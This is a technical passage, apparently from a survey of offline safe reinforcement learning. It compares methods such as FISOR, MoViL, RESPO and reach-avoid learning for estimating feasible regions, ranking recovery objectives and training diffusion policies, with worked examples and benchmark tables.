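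Jiang and colleagues define safety against the worst disturbance, such as a sudden change in the road surface, and prove that their discounted update converges under that definition. In training, however, they fit Q_h by squared error to a target that uses only the recorded next state. If similar transitions in the data lead to different next states, the network learns the average of their targets. The fitted function therefore may not protect against the worst disturbance in the data, let alone the worst one in the definition.

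### Learning the region as a series of sets

Wang and Zhang replace the value function with yes-or-no questions. Their method, Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), asks whether a state can stay safe for one step, then for two, and so on. Let K₀ be the set of states with no safety cost, and let Pre(K) be the states from which some action leads into K with probability one. The exact recursion is:

K_{k+1} = K_k ∩ Pre(K_k)

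K_k contains the states from which a policy can stay safe for the next k steps. With ten decisions a second, the car 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s can stay short of it for 11 steps under full braking, so it belongs to every set up to K₁₁ but not to K₁₂. The sets can only shrink as k increases. Wang and Zhang prove that their intersection is the feasible region if K₀ is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the transition probabilities vary continuously with state and action.

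Offline, nobody can test whether an arbitrary action leads into K_k. MoViL uses the logged transitions instead. At layer k it gives each transition the label

Y_k = (1 − z) × b_{k−1}(s′)

where z is 1 if the transition caused a violation or a physical failure, and b_{k−1}(s′) is 1 if the next state belongs to the estimated set from the layer before. A neural network H_k learns to predict the label from the state alone. The labels are always 0 or 1, however long the horizon.

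The expected label at a state is the probability p_k(s) that the behaviour policy's action leads to a safe continuation. Wang and Zhang weight positive labels by τ and negative ones by 1 − τ, with τ = 0.995 in the Dubins-car test. This pushes the network's output towards 1 wherever some logged actions succeed. If 10% of the logged actions at a state succeed, the ideal output there is about 0.96.

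Calibration then converts the output back into a probability. The weighting adds a fixed amount, ln(τ/(1 − τ)), to the log-odds. MoViL subtracts this amount and corrects the remaining bias with a single offset fitted on held-out trajectories. A state stays in the set if its calibrated probability is at least p_min, which Wang and Zhang set to 0.1. With a perfect fit, τ does not affect which states stay.

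MoViL sets the required share of safe actions explicitly, whereas in FISOR it follows from M, γ and τ. The number of layers in MoViL separately determines the horizon. Wang and Zhang varied p_min on three tasks. On DroneCircle, where a drone flies around a circular track, raising it from 0.005 to 0.2 greatly reduced cost but also reward. At 0.3, reward fell further and cost rose again.

If one layer of this recursion wrongly keeps a state, later layers can still remove it, but a wrongly removed state never returns. Its removal may also cause the states that lead to it to be removed. MoViL therefore keeps a state in the kth set, whatever the network predicts, if the state's own recorded trajectory continued for at least k steps without a violation. In a deterministic system, this trajectory proves that k safe steps were possible. With random transitions, it may have been safe only by chance.

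Training ends once the set has nearly stopped shrinking. In the Dubins-car test, the share of held-out states that pass every layer must change by at most 0.5 percentage points over a window of eight layers, in five consecutive checks. For the benchmark tasks, Wang and Zhang set a minimum of 20 layers and a maximum of 100. The maximum limits MoViL's horizon too, so even the exact K₁₀₀ includes a state whose unavoidable violation is 600 steps away. The stopping rule can also end training too soon. If each layer removes 0.05% of the held-out states, the share changes by only 0.35 percentage points across a window, which is within the tolerance, although another 100 layers would remove 5% of the states.

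### When the recursion finds the right region

Wang and Zhang prove a recovery theorem for deterministic systems. Let C be a set of safe states, and suppose that from every state in C the behaviour policy has a probability of at least α of taking an action that stays in C without a violation. Suppose also that at every layer the calibrated probability is at most ε₋ too low and at most ε₊ too high. If

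ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋

then every estimated set contains all of C and no state outside the true K_k. With p_min = 0.1 and errors of up to 0.05 either way, α must be at least 0.15.

The proof is by induction on k. From a state outside K_k, no action leads into the previous estimated set, because that set contains only states that can stay safe for k − 1 steps. The true probability of entering that set is therefore 0, so the estimate is at most ε₊, which is below the threshold. For a state in C, the true probability is at least α, so even an estimate that is too low by ε₋ meets the threshold.

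The error bound has to hold at every state in the previous set, including states far from any data. A user with only a fixed dataset cannot verify this, because held-out trajectories show the typical error where the data lie, not the largest error over the whole set.

The support condition is also strict near the boundary. Suppose the drivers in the log choose their braking uniformly at random between zero and the maximum of 5 m/s². At 10 m/s and exactly 10 metres from the wall, only full braking keeps the car feasible, and the drivers choose exactly full braking with probability zero. No positive α therefore satisfies the condition on the whole feasible region, so the theorem does not guarantee that all of it can be recovered.

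With p_min = 0.1, MoViL requires the hardest 10% of braking actions, in this case those of at least 4.5 m/s², to keep the car in the set at every step. Apart from protected recordings, the recursion therefore settles on the states from which constant braking at 4.5 m/s² is enough. At 10 m/s, MoViL would lose about 1.1 metres, because the boundary moves from 10 metres to about 11.1 metres. If the drivers had braked fully 10% of the time, a perfect fit would put the boundary at 10 metres. If they had never braked harder than 3 m/s², it would be at least 16.7 metres, and their log would contain no evidence that the car can stop in a shorter distance.

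### Checking actions at run time

MoViL uses its final set to check actions during operation. Two more networks each estimate the probability that an action in a given state leads into the set without a violation. As a precaution, MoViL uses the lower estimate as the action's score, much as FISOR uses the larger Q_h because higher values of Q_h mean less safety. An action passes if its score is at least 0.99.

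The proposed action comes from a simple policy that imitates good trajectories. In the benchmark tests, Wang and Zhang take the trajectories with a total cost of at most 10 and keep the 20% with the highest return. The policy outputs an average action and a spread. If the average action passes the check, the controller carries it out. Otherwise, the controller compares it with nine random variations and carries out whichever of the ten has the lowest predicted cost.

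The controller does not check the replacement action, so it carries out one of the ten candidates even if all of them would leave the set. The cost prediction also assumes that the behaviour policy takes over after the first action, so it favours actions from which the old operators would have done well. The theorem describes the estimated set and does not cover this fallback.

With random transitions, the threshold is again a tolerance for risk. An action with a 1% chance of leaving the set may still pass. If every action in a 100-step run carried that risk, the system would leave the set at least once in about 63% of runs.

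Wang and Zhang tested the effect of the check on eight simulated robot tasks. The imitation policy without a check earned the most reward, but its average cost came close to the limit. A variant that always intervened, choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, had a lower cost but earned much less reward. The full method had the lowest cost of the three and earned more reward than this variant. Frequent intervention thus worsened both cost and reward, possibly because random variations take the system away from the states in the imitation data.

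This may also explain another ablation, in which removing the protection of recorded safe stretches lowered reward and raised cost. Removing it can only make the sets smaller, so more proposed actions fail the check and the controller relies more often on its weaker fallback, which can raise cost even though the sets are stricter. Removing calibration left reward about the same and raised cost by less. None of the variants replaces MoViL's safety score with FISOR's Q_h while keeping the same policy and fallback, so the ablations do not show how much of the benefit comes from the new way of estimating the region.

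### A test against a known region

The Dubins-car comparison from the previous section, which used a grid computation as its reference, also included MoViL. Wang and Zhang trained FISOR and MoViL on the same 200,000 transitions, using three random seeds for each. They then classified 60,000 states, half from the whole area and half from a ring around the obstacle. Overlap is the number of states that both the method and the reference class as feasible, divided by the number that at least one of them classes as feasible.

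| Method | Overlap | Infeasible states accepted | Feasible states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| El-Hajj and colleagues (known dynamics) | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

Of the two feasible regions learned from logs, MoViL's is clearly more accurate. But FISOR's errors were all feasible states that it rejected, while MoViL accepted some infeasible states, which is the worse mistake under a zero-violation constraint.

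FISOR's errors are consistent with the effects of the expectile and of taking the larger of two critics, since both raise V_h, but the test does not separate the two. Wang and Zhang do not state whether they gave FISOR a distance or two-valued labels for h, so it is unclear whether the 73% rule applies. They ran the comparison themselves with the settings from FISOR's original paper, which Zheng and colleagues had chosen for other tasks. A run with τ closer to 1 would show how much of the 5.52% is due to the choice of τ.

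FISOR does not always err on the safe side, but the two mechanisms that can make it accept infeasible states could have almost no effect in this task. Its discounted update accepts infeasible states when the violation is far away, but here an unavoidable head-on collision is at most about ten steps away. Averaging over outcomes allows risky actions only when transitions are random, and here they are deterministic.

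The data also suit MoViL's theorem unusually well. The logged steering actions were either uniformly random or at the limits of the steering range. Close to the obstacle, the sharpest possible turn is often the only one that avoids it, and that turn appears in this log with substantial probability. Many of the starting states were also near the obstacle. Data from human drivers would contain few such examples. The short horizon also helped MoViL. Its average overlap passed 99% at the eighth layer, and all three runs stopped by the 23rd.

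The car's state has only three dimensions, two for position and one for heading. Sampling a six-dimensional system with the same number of points along each dimension would take 200,000 squared, or 40 billion, transitions.

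## Separate objectives for feasible and infeasible states

An estimate of the feasible region does not settle what the policy should do outside it. The obvious training problem has no answer there:

maximise V_r^π(s) subject to V_h^π(s) ≤ 0

At an infeasible state, V_h^π(s) is positive for every policy, so no policy meets the constraint. Policies can still differ greatly in how much harm they do. If the braking car is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s if it brakes fully at once and at 10 m/s if it never brakes. Both policies violate the constraint, so the constraint alone gives no reason to prefer braking.

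A controller can end up in an infeasible state because it started there, a disturbance pushed it there, or its estimate of the feasible region was wrong. The usual remedy is to train with two objectives. In feasible states, the policy maximises reward subject to the constraint. In infeasible states, a violation is certain, so the policy ignores reward and minimises the violation. Methods differ in how they measure the size of a violation and in how far they can train for reward and safety separately.

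### Reach-avoid values

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, combine a task and a safety requirement in one value. The system has to reach a target without failing on the way. Their method learns online, meaning that it tries actions and observes the results. It uses two functions of the state: a target function l(s), which is negative when the system is in the target, and a failure function g(s), which plays the role of h and is positive when the system has failed. A trajectory has the value:

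min over τ ≥ 0 of max{ l(s_τ), g(s_0), …, g(s_τ) }

For each possible arrival time τ, the formula takes the largest of the target function at that time and all the failure values up to then. It then picks the best arrival time. The result can be negative only if the trajectory reaches the target before any failure. Under the best actions, the value satisfies the reach-avoid Bellman equation, which relates each state to the next:

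V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over a of V(s′) } }

The inner minimum compares arriving now with carrying on. The outer maximum keeps the value positive at every failed state, whatever lies beyond it.

Suppose a hazard spans the full width of a corridor, with a robot on one side and its target on the other. The robot can reach the target, or it can stay safe by standing still, but it cannot do both. The outer maximum stops the target from lowering the value of states on the near side. Hsu and colleagues warn that solving the two problems separately and combining the solutions is not enough, because the best action for one may rule out the other.

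A state can have a negative reach-avoid value even if the system becomes unsafe after reaching the target. If the target is any position less than 1 metre from the wall, the car at 8 metres and 10 m/s has a negative value because it passes through the target just before it crashes. For lasting safety, the designer must choose a target in which the system can remain, such as standing still less than 1 metre from the wall.

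To make the update converge, Hsu and colleagues discount it:

V(s) = (1 − γ) max{l(s), g(s)} + γ max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over a of V(s′) } }

The first maximum is never smaller than the second, so discounting can only raise the value and shrink the set of states that pass. With an exact solution of the discounted reach-avoid equation, this set therefore contains no state from which the task is impossible, and under mild conditions it grows to the true set as γ approaches 1. The discounted update in FISOR has the opposite bias, because its extra term is h(s) alone, which lowers the value and enlarges the region.

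The reach-avoid value can only represent tasks that succeed or fail. Its sign also doesn't distinguish between violating a constraint and failing to reach the target. For example, a car that has run out of fuel far from its target has a positive value even though it is safe. Maximising an arbitrary reward while keeping track of safety therefore requires two value functions.

### Two objectives learned online

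*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a method of that kind, RCRL, which also learns online. Its objective has one part for each kind of state:

maximise E[ V_r^π(s) · 1(s feasible) − V_h^π(s) · 1(s infeasible) ]

subject to V_h^π(s) ≤ 0 at every feasible start state. The indicator 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so each state contributes either its reward or its worst future violation.

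RCRL enforces the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier that a neural network outputs for each state. The multiplier should settle at small values in feasible states and large values in infeasible ones. This avoids the problem with a single shared multiplier, which infeasible states push up for all states. But the policy, the value functions and the multiplier still train together, and Zheng and colleagues attribute severe instability to this coupling. The objective also refers to the largest feasible region, which an online learner does not know when training begins. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* identifies finding that region as the main difficulty.

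*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that RCRL, which trains online, is safe only after it has converged, and that it causes more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the feasible region. An offline learner avoids those violations, but it can't locate the boundary by exploring.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the split but object to measuring safety outside the feasible region by the worst violation. Suppose a robot is standing in a hazard of severity 1, and the only way out crosses three steps of severity 10. Its worst violation is 1 if it stays and 10 if it leaves, so a policy that minimises the worst violation stays in the hazard forever.

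Their online method, RESPO, minimises the discounted sum of violations instead. With γ = 0.99, the sum is 100 for staying and about 30 for crossing, so the robot leaves. Ganai and colleagues prove more generally that, in deterministic systems over an infinite horizon, the optimal RESPO policy gets back into the feasible region if some policy can, provided γ is close enough to 1. In this example, γ must exceed about 0.965. At 0.95, the sum is 20 for staying and about 28 for crossing, so the robot stays.

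The sum also provides a more informative training signal. If a change to the policy removes 50 minor violations but leaves the worst one unchanged, V_c^π falls, whereas V_h^π stays the same at every state that precedes the worst violation.

RESPO's second change concerns random transitions. Ganai and colleagues define φ^π(s) as the probability that policy π ever violates the constraint from s. It satisfies its own recursion:

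φ^π(s) = max{ 1(s unsafe), E[φ^π(s′)] }

Let φ*(s) be this probability under a policy with the lowest discounted cost. The objective becomes:

maximise E[ V_r^π(s) · (1 − φ*(s)) − V_c^π(s) · φ*(s) ]

In a deterministic system, φ* is either 0 or 1, so the formula reduces to the two-part split, with the constraint V_c^π = 0 inside the feasible region. In a stochastic system, it blends the two objectives. Under the strict definition, the car with a one-in-a-million chance of brake failure can only stand still. In RESPO, its φ* is close to zero wherever it has room to stop, so the objective there is mostly reward.

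However, the blend again lets reward offset cost, at a rate that depends on how each is scaled. At a state with φ* = 0.3, the sum weights reward by 0.7 and cost by 0.3, so multiplying all rewards by 100 makes violations count for a hundredth as much relative to reward. A fixed Lagrange multiplier has the same weakness.

### FISOR's decoupled objective

FISOR takes over RCRL's two-part objective and adds a limit on how far the policy may depart from the logged behaviour. It estimates the region beforehand, so the policy cannot move the boundary while it trains. V_r^π and V_h^π would still change with every change to the policy, so Zheng and colleagues replace them with quantities that they can also compute in advance. These are the advantages of an action over the best available one:

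A_r*(s, a) = Q_r*(s, a) − V_r*(s) and A_h*(s, a) = Q_h*(s, a) − V_h*(s)

The reward advantage A_r* is zero for the action that earns most and negative for the rest. The safety advantage A_h* is zero for the safest action and positive for riskier ones. The new objective is:

- where V_h*(s) ≤ 0, maximise the average of A_r*(s, a) over the policy's actions, and use only actions with Q_h*(s, a) ≤ 0;
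- where V_h*(s) > 0, minimise the average of A_h*(s, a).

Neither part contains the value of the policy under training. Its solution is a weighted imitation of the log, which the next section explains.

Lemma 1 in Zheng and colleagues' paper justifies the replacement through three claims, one each about safety, recovery and reward. The safety claim is that a policy restricted to actions with Q_h* ≤ 0 satisfies V_h^π ≤ 0 throughout the feasible region. In a deterministic system, this follows because if Q_h*(s, a) = max{h(s), V_h*(s′)} is at most zero, then the current state is safe and the next one is feasible, so the same argument applies at s′.

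The argument holds only for the undiscounted value. With h = −1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted Q_h can be zero while the next state has a value of about +0.01. The policy can therefore leave the estimated region by taking only permitted actions. This happens when a violation 325 steps away comes one step closer.

For recovery, minimising A_h* minimises the worst future violation because V_h* never rises along a trajectory that always takes a safest action.

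The claim about reward is that maximising the average of A_r* at each state maximises V_r^π. The proof uses a standard identity. Let η(π) be the expected discounted reward of π, and let π_r* be the policy with the highest reward. Then:

η(π) = η(π_r*) + the sum of A_r*(s, a) over the states and actions that π visits, discounted and averaged

Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so the sum measures how much π loses relative to π_r*. An unrestricted policy can make every term zero, so choosing the best action in each state is optimal. The safety restriction may forbid the zero-advantage action. The total loss then depends on which states the policy visits, and the action with the smallest immediate loss can lead to a larger loss later. Zheng and colleagues prove the three claims separately, and their proof for reward omits the safety restriction.

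### A reward critic that ignores safety

For example, suppose a delivery robot is at a junction. Action a1 takes it into a corridor where a delivery with a reward of 10 lies behind a hazard. Entering the corridor is safe because the robot can stop there, but it must take an unsafe action to collect the delivery, and its reward is 0 if it continues safely. Action a2 is also safe and takes the robot along a clear route to a delivery with a reward of 5.

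FISOR trains its reward critic, the networks that estimate Q_r* and V_r*, with Kostrikov and colleagues' method, which moves V_r towards the values of the best logged actions and fits Q_r to r + γV_r(s′). Neither step uses h or Q_h, and the log contains both safe and unsafe trajectories. Without discounting, the ideal critic therefore gives a1 a value of 10 and a2 a value of 5. The policy takes a1, but the unsafe action is forbidden in the corridor, so its return is 0, while the best safe policy has a return of 5.

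The identity explains the loss. Relative to the unrestricted optimum of 10, action a1 loses nothing at the junction, but the safe action in the corridor loses 10. Action a2 loses 5 at the junction and nothing after it. FISOR compares only the losses at the junction.

The flaw lowers reward but does not undermine the safety claim, because the policy stays safe throughout. It also depends on the mix of actions in the data. With an expectile of τ = 0.9, the critic assigns the corridor a value above 5 only if more than 10% of the logged actions there are the unsafe one. With two-valued labels and M = 25, FISOR's cautious region estimate classifies the corridor as infeasible once the unsafe share exceeds about 27%, and the restriction at the junction then rules out a1. FISOR makes the wrong choice between those two shares. These figures are derived from the loss functions, not measured in an experiment.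 In Zheng and colleagues' navigation task, agents that start in the feasible region find direct and safe paths to the goal, so the flaw evidently does not harm performance in every task with a hazard in the way.

The consistent remedy is to let the reward critic look ahead only through actions that the policy may take:

Q_safe(s, a) = r + γ max of Q_safe(s′, a′) over actions a′ with Q_h*(s′, a′) ≤ 0

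Only the safe action remains in the corridor, so a1 is worth 0 and the policy correctly chooses a2. The reach-avoid equation does the same for a target, using the failure function to block any value gained after a failure.

Choudhury, Brahmanage, Kumar and Paruchuri (2026) apply this approach to offline learning in *Persistent Safety Set Guided Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. According to Wang and Zhang, the method prevents the reward critic from bootstrapping through unsafe transitions. Bootstrapping means using the critic's own estimate for the next state in the training target, which is how the reward of 10 in the corridor enters the estimate at the junction. If the unsafe action itself earns the 10, discarding only later rewards would leave the error in place, so the estimate of V_r in the corridor has to exclude that action altogether.

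This makes the reward critic depend on the safety estimate, but not the reverse, so a developer can still estimate the region first, then the reward values, then the policy. However, mistakes in the region now affect the reward estimates too. If the region wrongly excludes a bridge that every good route crosses, the corrected critic assigns no value to anything beyond it, and the reward estimates at states far from the bridge no longer favor heading that way.

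Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), an older offline method, updates its reward values only on state-action pairs that it considers safe, and it treats out-of-distribution actions as unsafe. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, CPQ stayed under the cost limit on all nine driving tasks, but its average reward was −0.06, compared with 0.36 for FISOR. The two methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows that an overcautious filter is a plausible risk but does not measure its effect.

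*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) trains only within the safe set. Its behaviour policy, built by hand or from an existing dataset, takes only actions that keep the system in that set, and the training target for reward uses the same policy. The policy need not perform well, but it must be random enough to explore the safe set. This removes the corridor problem because the data contain no rewards from unsafe states, but it also leaves training without examples of recovery from those states.

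### What to minimise outside the region

The other half of FISOR's objective is meant for recovery, and here the choice of V_h causes a difficulty. In a deterministic system, a safe but infeasible state has no action that leads directly into the feasible region, because such an action would make the state itself feasible. The system can therefore enter the feasible region only from an unsafe state, so a useful recovery objective has to favour leaving unsafe states.

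With two-valued labels, the worst-violation objective does not. At an unsafe state h = M, and no later value can exceed M, so for every action:

Q_h = (1 − γ)M + γ max{M, V_h(s′)} = (1 − γ)M + γM = M

Under FISOR's setting, an action that leaves the hazard at once and one that stays there forever both get a value of 25. The safety advantage is therefore zero for all actions, so the policy imitates the logged operators. Discounting favours actions that postpone a violation, but it has no effect once the violation has begun.

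A graded h solves only part of the problem. If h measures how far a vehicle is over a line and the vehicle is now 2 metres over, the objective penalises going further but does not distinguish driving back from staying put, because both have a Q_h of 2.

Cumulative cost distinguishes between leaving the unsafe states early, late or never. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and γ = 0.99, leaving after three unsafe steps gives a cumulative cost of 2.97, leaving after 30 gives about 26 and never leaving gives 100. Zheng and colleagues begin with an objective that minimises V_c outside the feasible region and later change it to V_h. They prefer V_h because V_c ≤ 0 leaves no margin for error. That is a good argument about the test for feasibility, but it does not apply outside the region, where the objective only has to rank actions and there is no threshold to satisfy.

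The worst violation is the better measure when one severe event causes most of the damage. For the car heading for the wall, impact speed matters far more than the number of steps spent in contact. If severity 10 in the earlier example would destroy the robot, then crossing, as RESPO's policy does, is the wrong choice. A designer can account for this by weighting severe violations much more heavily, but a log that records only 0 or 1 doesn't show how severe each violation was.

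| Method | Training | Where safety seems possible | What it minimises elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid learning | online | reach-avoid value | the same reach-avoid value |
| RCRL | online | reward, with V_h^π ≤ 0 | worst violation |
| RESPO | online | reward, with V_c^π = 0 | discounted sum of violations |
| FISOR | offline | reward advantage, over actions with Q_h* ≤ 0 | worst violation |
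| MoViL | offline | imitation of good trajectories | predicted total cost, over ten candidate actions |

The RESPO row describes deterministic systems. MoViL switches whenever the proposed action fails its safety check. MoViL's cost prediction uses a discount of 0.95. This is low enough that, in the robot example, minimizing an otherwise exact cost objective would keep the robot in the hazard.

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of the infeasible half of the objective by setting the weight of every logged action in infeasible states to zero. On CarButton1, where a simulated car must press the right buttons among hazards, normalized cost rose from 0.26 to 4.61. On CarGoal2, where the car drives to a series of goals, it rose from 0.33 to 5.46. Normalized cost is the cost per episode divided by the limit, which is 10 in these tasks, so the cost per episode on CarGoal2 rose from about 3 to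 about 55. Cost rose on all six tasks, and only CarPush1, with a normalized cost of 0.86, stayed under the limit.

The result shows that the policy needs some training in infeasible states. It provides little evidence on whether the worst violation is the right quantity to minimise, because a weight of zero removes those states from the policy's training altogether, so the network has to extrapolate from other states. Plain imitation in infeasible states would be a more informative comparison, as would a version that keeps V_h to define the feasible region and minimises V_c outside it. Imitation alone may account for much of the recovery, since most operators who enter a hazard eventually leave it.

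The size of the increase also implies that, in these tasks, FISOR must often have relied on its second objective, which applies in states that it classed as infeasible, whether or not they really were. If every episode had begun in a feasible state and the restriction on actions had worked perfectly, the policy would never have reached an infeasible state and the change would hardly have mattered.

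### States in the wrong branch

When FISOR mistakes an infeasible state for a feasible one, it pursues reward in a state where each step of delay makes the outcome worse. Suppose it classifies the car as feasible at 8 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, and also classifies coasting as safe. If it coasts for four steps before the error becomes apparent, it starts braking at 4 metres and hits the wall at about 7.7 m/s, compared with 4.5 m/s if it had braked immediately.

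The opposite error is to treat a feasible state as infeasible. If a car wrongly treats 12 metres as too close, it brakes, stops 2 metres short of the wall and loses some time. If the policy misjudges a whole area in this way, it may never resume the task. All of FISOR's errors in Wang and Zhang's Dubins-car test were feasible states treated as infeasible.

Misclassifying a feasible state as infeasible can also reduce safety, because FISOR forbids actions with a positive Q_h only in states it classifies as feasible. In states it classifies as infeasible, it only favors safer actions, and the requirement to stay close to the logged data leaves some probability on dangerous ones. To limit this risk at run time, FISOR samples 16 actions from the policy and executes the one with the lowest Q_h.

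*Safe Score Matching* (2026), an online method with the same two branches, limits when the dangerous error of classifying an infeasible state as feasible can occur. If the safety critic's error is at most ε, this can happen only when 0 < V_h* ≤ ε, and lowering the threshold from 0 to −ε prevents it. The same rule applies to actions and Q_h. The method estimates V_h as the minimum over a sample of actions, which cannot be lower than the minimum over all actions. For a given critic, sampling can therefore only send more states to the safety branch.

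When h is a distance, the stricter threshold with an ε of half a metre makes the car brake half a metre earlier, or up to a metre earlier if the critic also overestimates the risk. Two-valued labels leave much less room for critic error. A feasible state has an exact value of −1, but the critic may put it as high as −1 + ε, so the state is certain to pass the threshold of −ε only if ε is at most 0.5. With M = 25, the values span 26 units, so the critic would have to be accurate to within about 2% of that range at every state.

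## Policies by weighted behaviour cloning, diffusion and critic gradients

FISOR's two objectives compare the actions available in a single state, using advantages that are already fixed when policy training begins. This makes them simple enough to solve exactly. In a feasible state, the policy maximises the average of A_r without departing too far from the behaviour policy π_β. Zheng and colleagues measure the departure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π/π_β) over the actions that π takes. With a multiplier μ for the divergence limit and λ for the condition that probabilities add up to 1, the optimum satisfies:

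A_r(s, a) − μ[ln π(a|s) − ln π_β(a|s) + 1] − λ = 0

Solving for π gives π_β(a|s) times exp(A_r/μ), up to a constant. The same calculation works in infeasible states with −A_h in place of A_r. The optimal policy is therefore proportional to π_β(a|s) · w(s, a), where the weight w is:

- exp(α₁ A_r(s, a)) if V_h(s) ≤ 0 and Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0;
- 0 if V_h(s) ≤ 0 and Q_h(s, a) > 0;
- exp(−α₂ A_h(s, a)) if V_h(s) > 0.

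### What the weights do

FISOR uses α₁ = 3 and α₂ = 5 in every task. In a feasible state, a permitted action has a weight of 1 if its advantage is 0, about 4.5 if it is 0.5, and about 20 if it is 1. Exact advantages would never exceed 0. FISOR's are positive for good actions because its estimate of V_r is an expectile that lies below the value of the best logged actions.

Suppose the logged operators choose three actions equally often, with advantages of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the third is unsafe. Without the safety condition, the policy would take the third action 79% of the time. The safety condition gives that action a weight of zero, so the policy takes the second action 82% of the time.

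Training caps these weights at 100, the value reached at an advantage of ln(100)/3, or about 1.54. Actions with advantages of 1.6 and 3 therefore get the same weight, although without the cap the second would get 67 times the weight of the first.

In infeasible states, the weights are capped at 150. With M = 25 and γ = 0.99, an action that delays an unavoidable violation from 10 steps ahead to 11 lowers Q_h by about 0.24, which multiplies its weight by 3.2. The weights also limit the harm when FISOR misclassifies a feasible state as infeasible. In the earlier example, where half of the logged actions are safe and V_h is about 1.57, the safe actions get the maximum weight and the unsafe ones almost none, so the policy stays safe but ignores reward.

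Solving the problem exactly for a given divergence limit ε would require different temperatures α₁ and α₂ in each state. FISOR fixes them instead, so training does not use ε. If a share p of the logged actions in a feasible state is safe, any policy restricted to those actions has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p), which is 4.6 when p is 1%. A strict limit below that value would leave no solution. Fixed temperatures avoid this conflict by putting safety before imitation, so the policy can diverge from the logged behaviour as far as safety requires.

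The formula contains π_β, which is unknown, but the logged actions are samples from it. FISOR therefore only has to imitate each logged action in proportion to its weight, which is called weighted behaviour cloning.

Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *FAWAC*, use one formula in all states:

w = exp( (A_r − ν A_c) / λ )

The cost advantage A_c is how much more future cost the action brings than the policy's average, and λ is a fixed temperature. The multiplier ν rises when the expected cost V_c exceeds a budget κ. Feasibility here means V_c ≤ κ, which limits the expected total cost rather than the cost at the worst future moment.

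Since ν is a Lagrange multiplier, a high reward can again offset cost. With 1/λ = 3, an action with A_r = 1 and A_c = 0.5 has a weight of 4.5 at ν = 1 and 1 at ν = 2. The weight drops below 0.01 only when ν exceeds about 5. FISOR gives zero weight to any action that fails its test, whatever the reward.

The derivation assumes that the budget is achievable from every state in the dataset, but Koirala and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold. They also prove that the average V_c is at most κ + 2√(2δ) γε_c/(1 − γ)², where δ is the divergence limit and ε_c is the largest average cost advantage. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_c = 0.1, the second term is 280. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted cost can't exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound provides no useful guarantee at these values.

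### Sampling from the weighted distribution

Weighted cloning still needs a model that can represent the resulting distribution. FISOR uses a diffusion model, which generates a sample by removing noise in steps. Training takes a logged action a in state s, draws a random noise level i and a random number z from the standard normal distribution (one for each dimension of the action), and mixes the two:

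a_i = ρ_i a + σ_i z

The designer chooses ρ_i and σ_i in advance so that a_i is close to the original action at the lowest noise level and almost pure noise at the highest. A neural network learns by least squares to predict z from a_i, s and i. To generate an action, the controller starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this at each lower level. FISOR uses five noise levels.

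The prediction with the smallest squared error is an average over all the logged actions that could have produced a_i. Suppose steering values of −1 and +1 are equally common in some state, and the noisy value is 0.3 at a level with ρ = 1 and σ = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the noisy value came from +1 with 92% probability. The average original action is about 0.83, so denoising moves the sample towards +1.

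To sample from the weighted distribution, FISOR multiplies each squared error by the weight of the logged action:

loss = average of w(s, a) · (z − predicted z)²

If the steering value −1 has a weight of 20 and +1 has a weight of 1, the average for the same noisy value becomes −0.29, and denoising moves the sample towards −1. A log with 20 times as many examples of −1 would have the same effect.

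The general argument follows the same steps. The probability that a_i came from a is proportional to π_β(a|s) times the normal density of a_i around ρ_i a. Weighting the loss multiplies this by w, and π_β · w is proportional to the optimal policy. At every noise level, the best prediction is therefore the same as for a model trained on samples from the optimal policy, so denoising generates actions from that policy. Others had already used the weighted loss, and Zheng and colleagues proved that a model trained with it samples from exactly the optimal policy.

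A common alternative trains the diffusion model on all logged actions and uses a second network to guide generation. This guidance network must use a partly noised action to predict how good the finished action will be. Zheng and colleagues avoid it because it is hard to train and introduces additional errors. Another option is to adjust the model to maximise the critic's value directly, but this requires calculating gradients through every denoising step, which takes a lot of computation.

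The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network that can fit any function. With finite data, a few heavily weighted transitions can dominate the training loss. FISOR trains the diffusion model on batches of 2,048 transitions. If 20 of them have the maximum weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the batch's effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is only about 80.

Giving an unsafe action zero weight also only removes it from training. The loss does not penalise the network for generating that action, for example by interpolating between two safe ones.

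### Two safe actions with an unsafe average

Interpolation is a much bigger problem for the simpler policies that many methods use, which output the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian. Suppose logged drivers avoid an obstacle by steering to −1 or +1 equally often, and any steering value between −0.5 and 0.5 hits it. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Actions sampled from it hit the obstacle 38% of the time, and the most likely action is to drive straight into it. Even if swerving left has 20 times the weight of swerving right, the collision rate is still 17%.

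*Safe Score Matching* objects to earlier reachability-based methods for the same reason. The set of permitted actions can consist of separate parts, and a distribution with one peak can't cover them without also covering the gap between them. In a demonstration with a simulated quadrotor, the paper's diffusion policy sometimes passed obstacles on the left and sometimes on the right from almost the same starting position.

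Zheng and colleagues tested how much the diffusion model matters by replacing it with a Gaussian policy on six tasks. The table gives normalized cost.

| Task | Gaussian policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| CarButton2 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| CarPush1 | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| CarPush2 | 4.45 | 0.89 |
| CarGoal1 | 2.71 | 0.83 |
| CarGoal2 | 2.82 | 0.33 |

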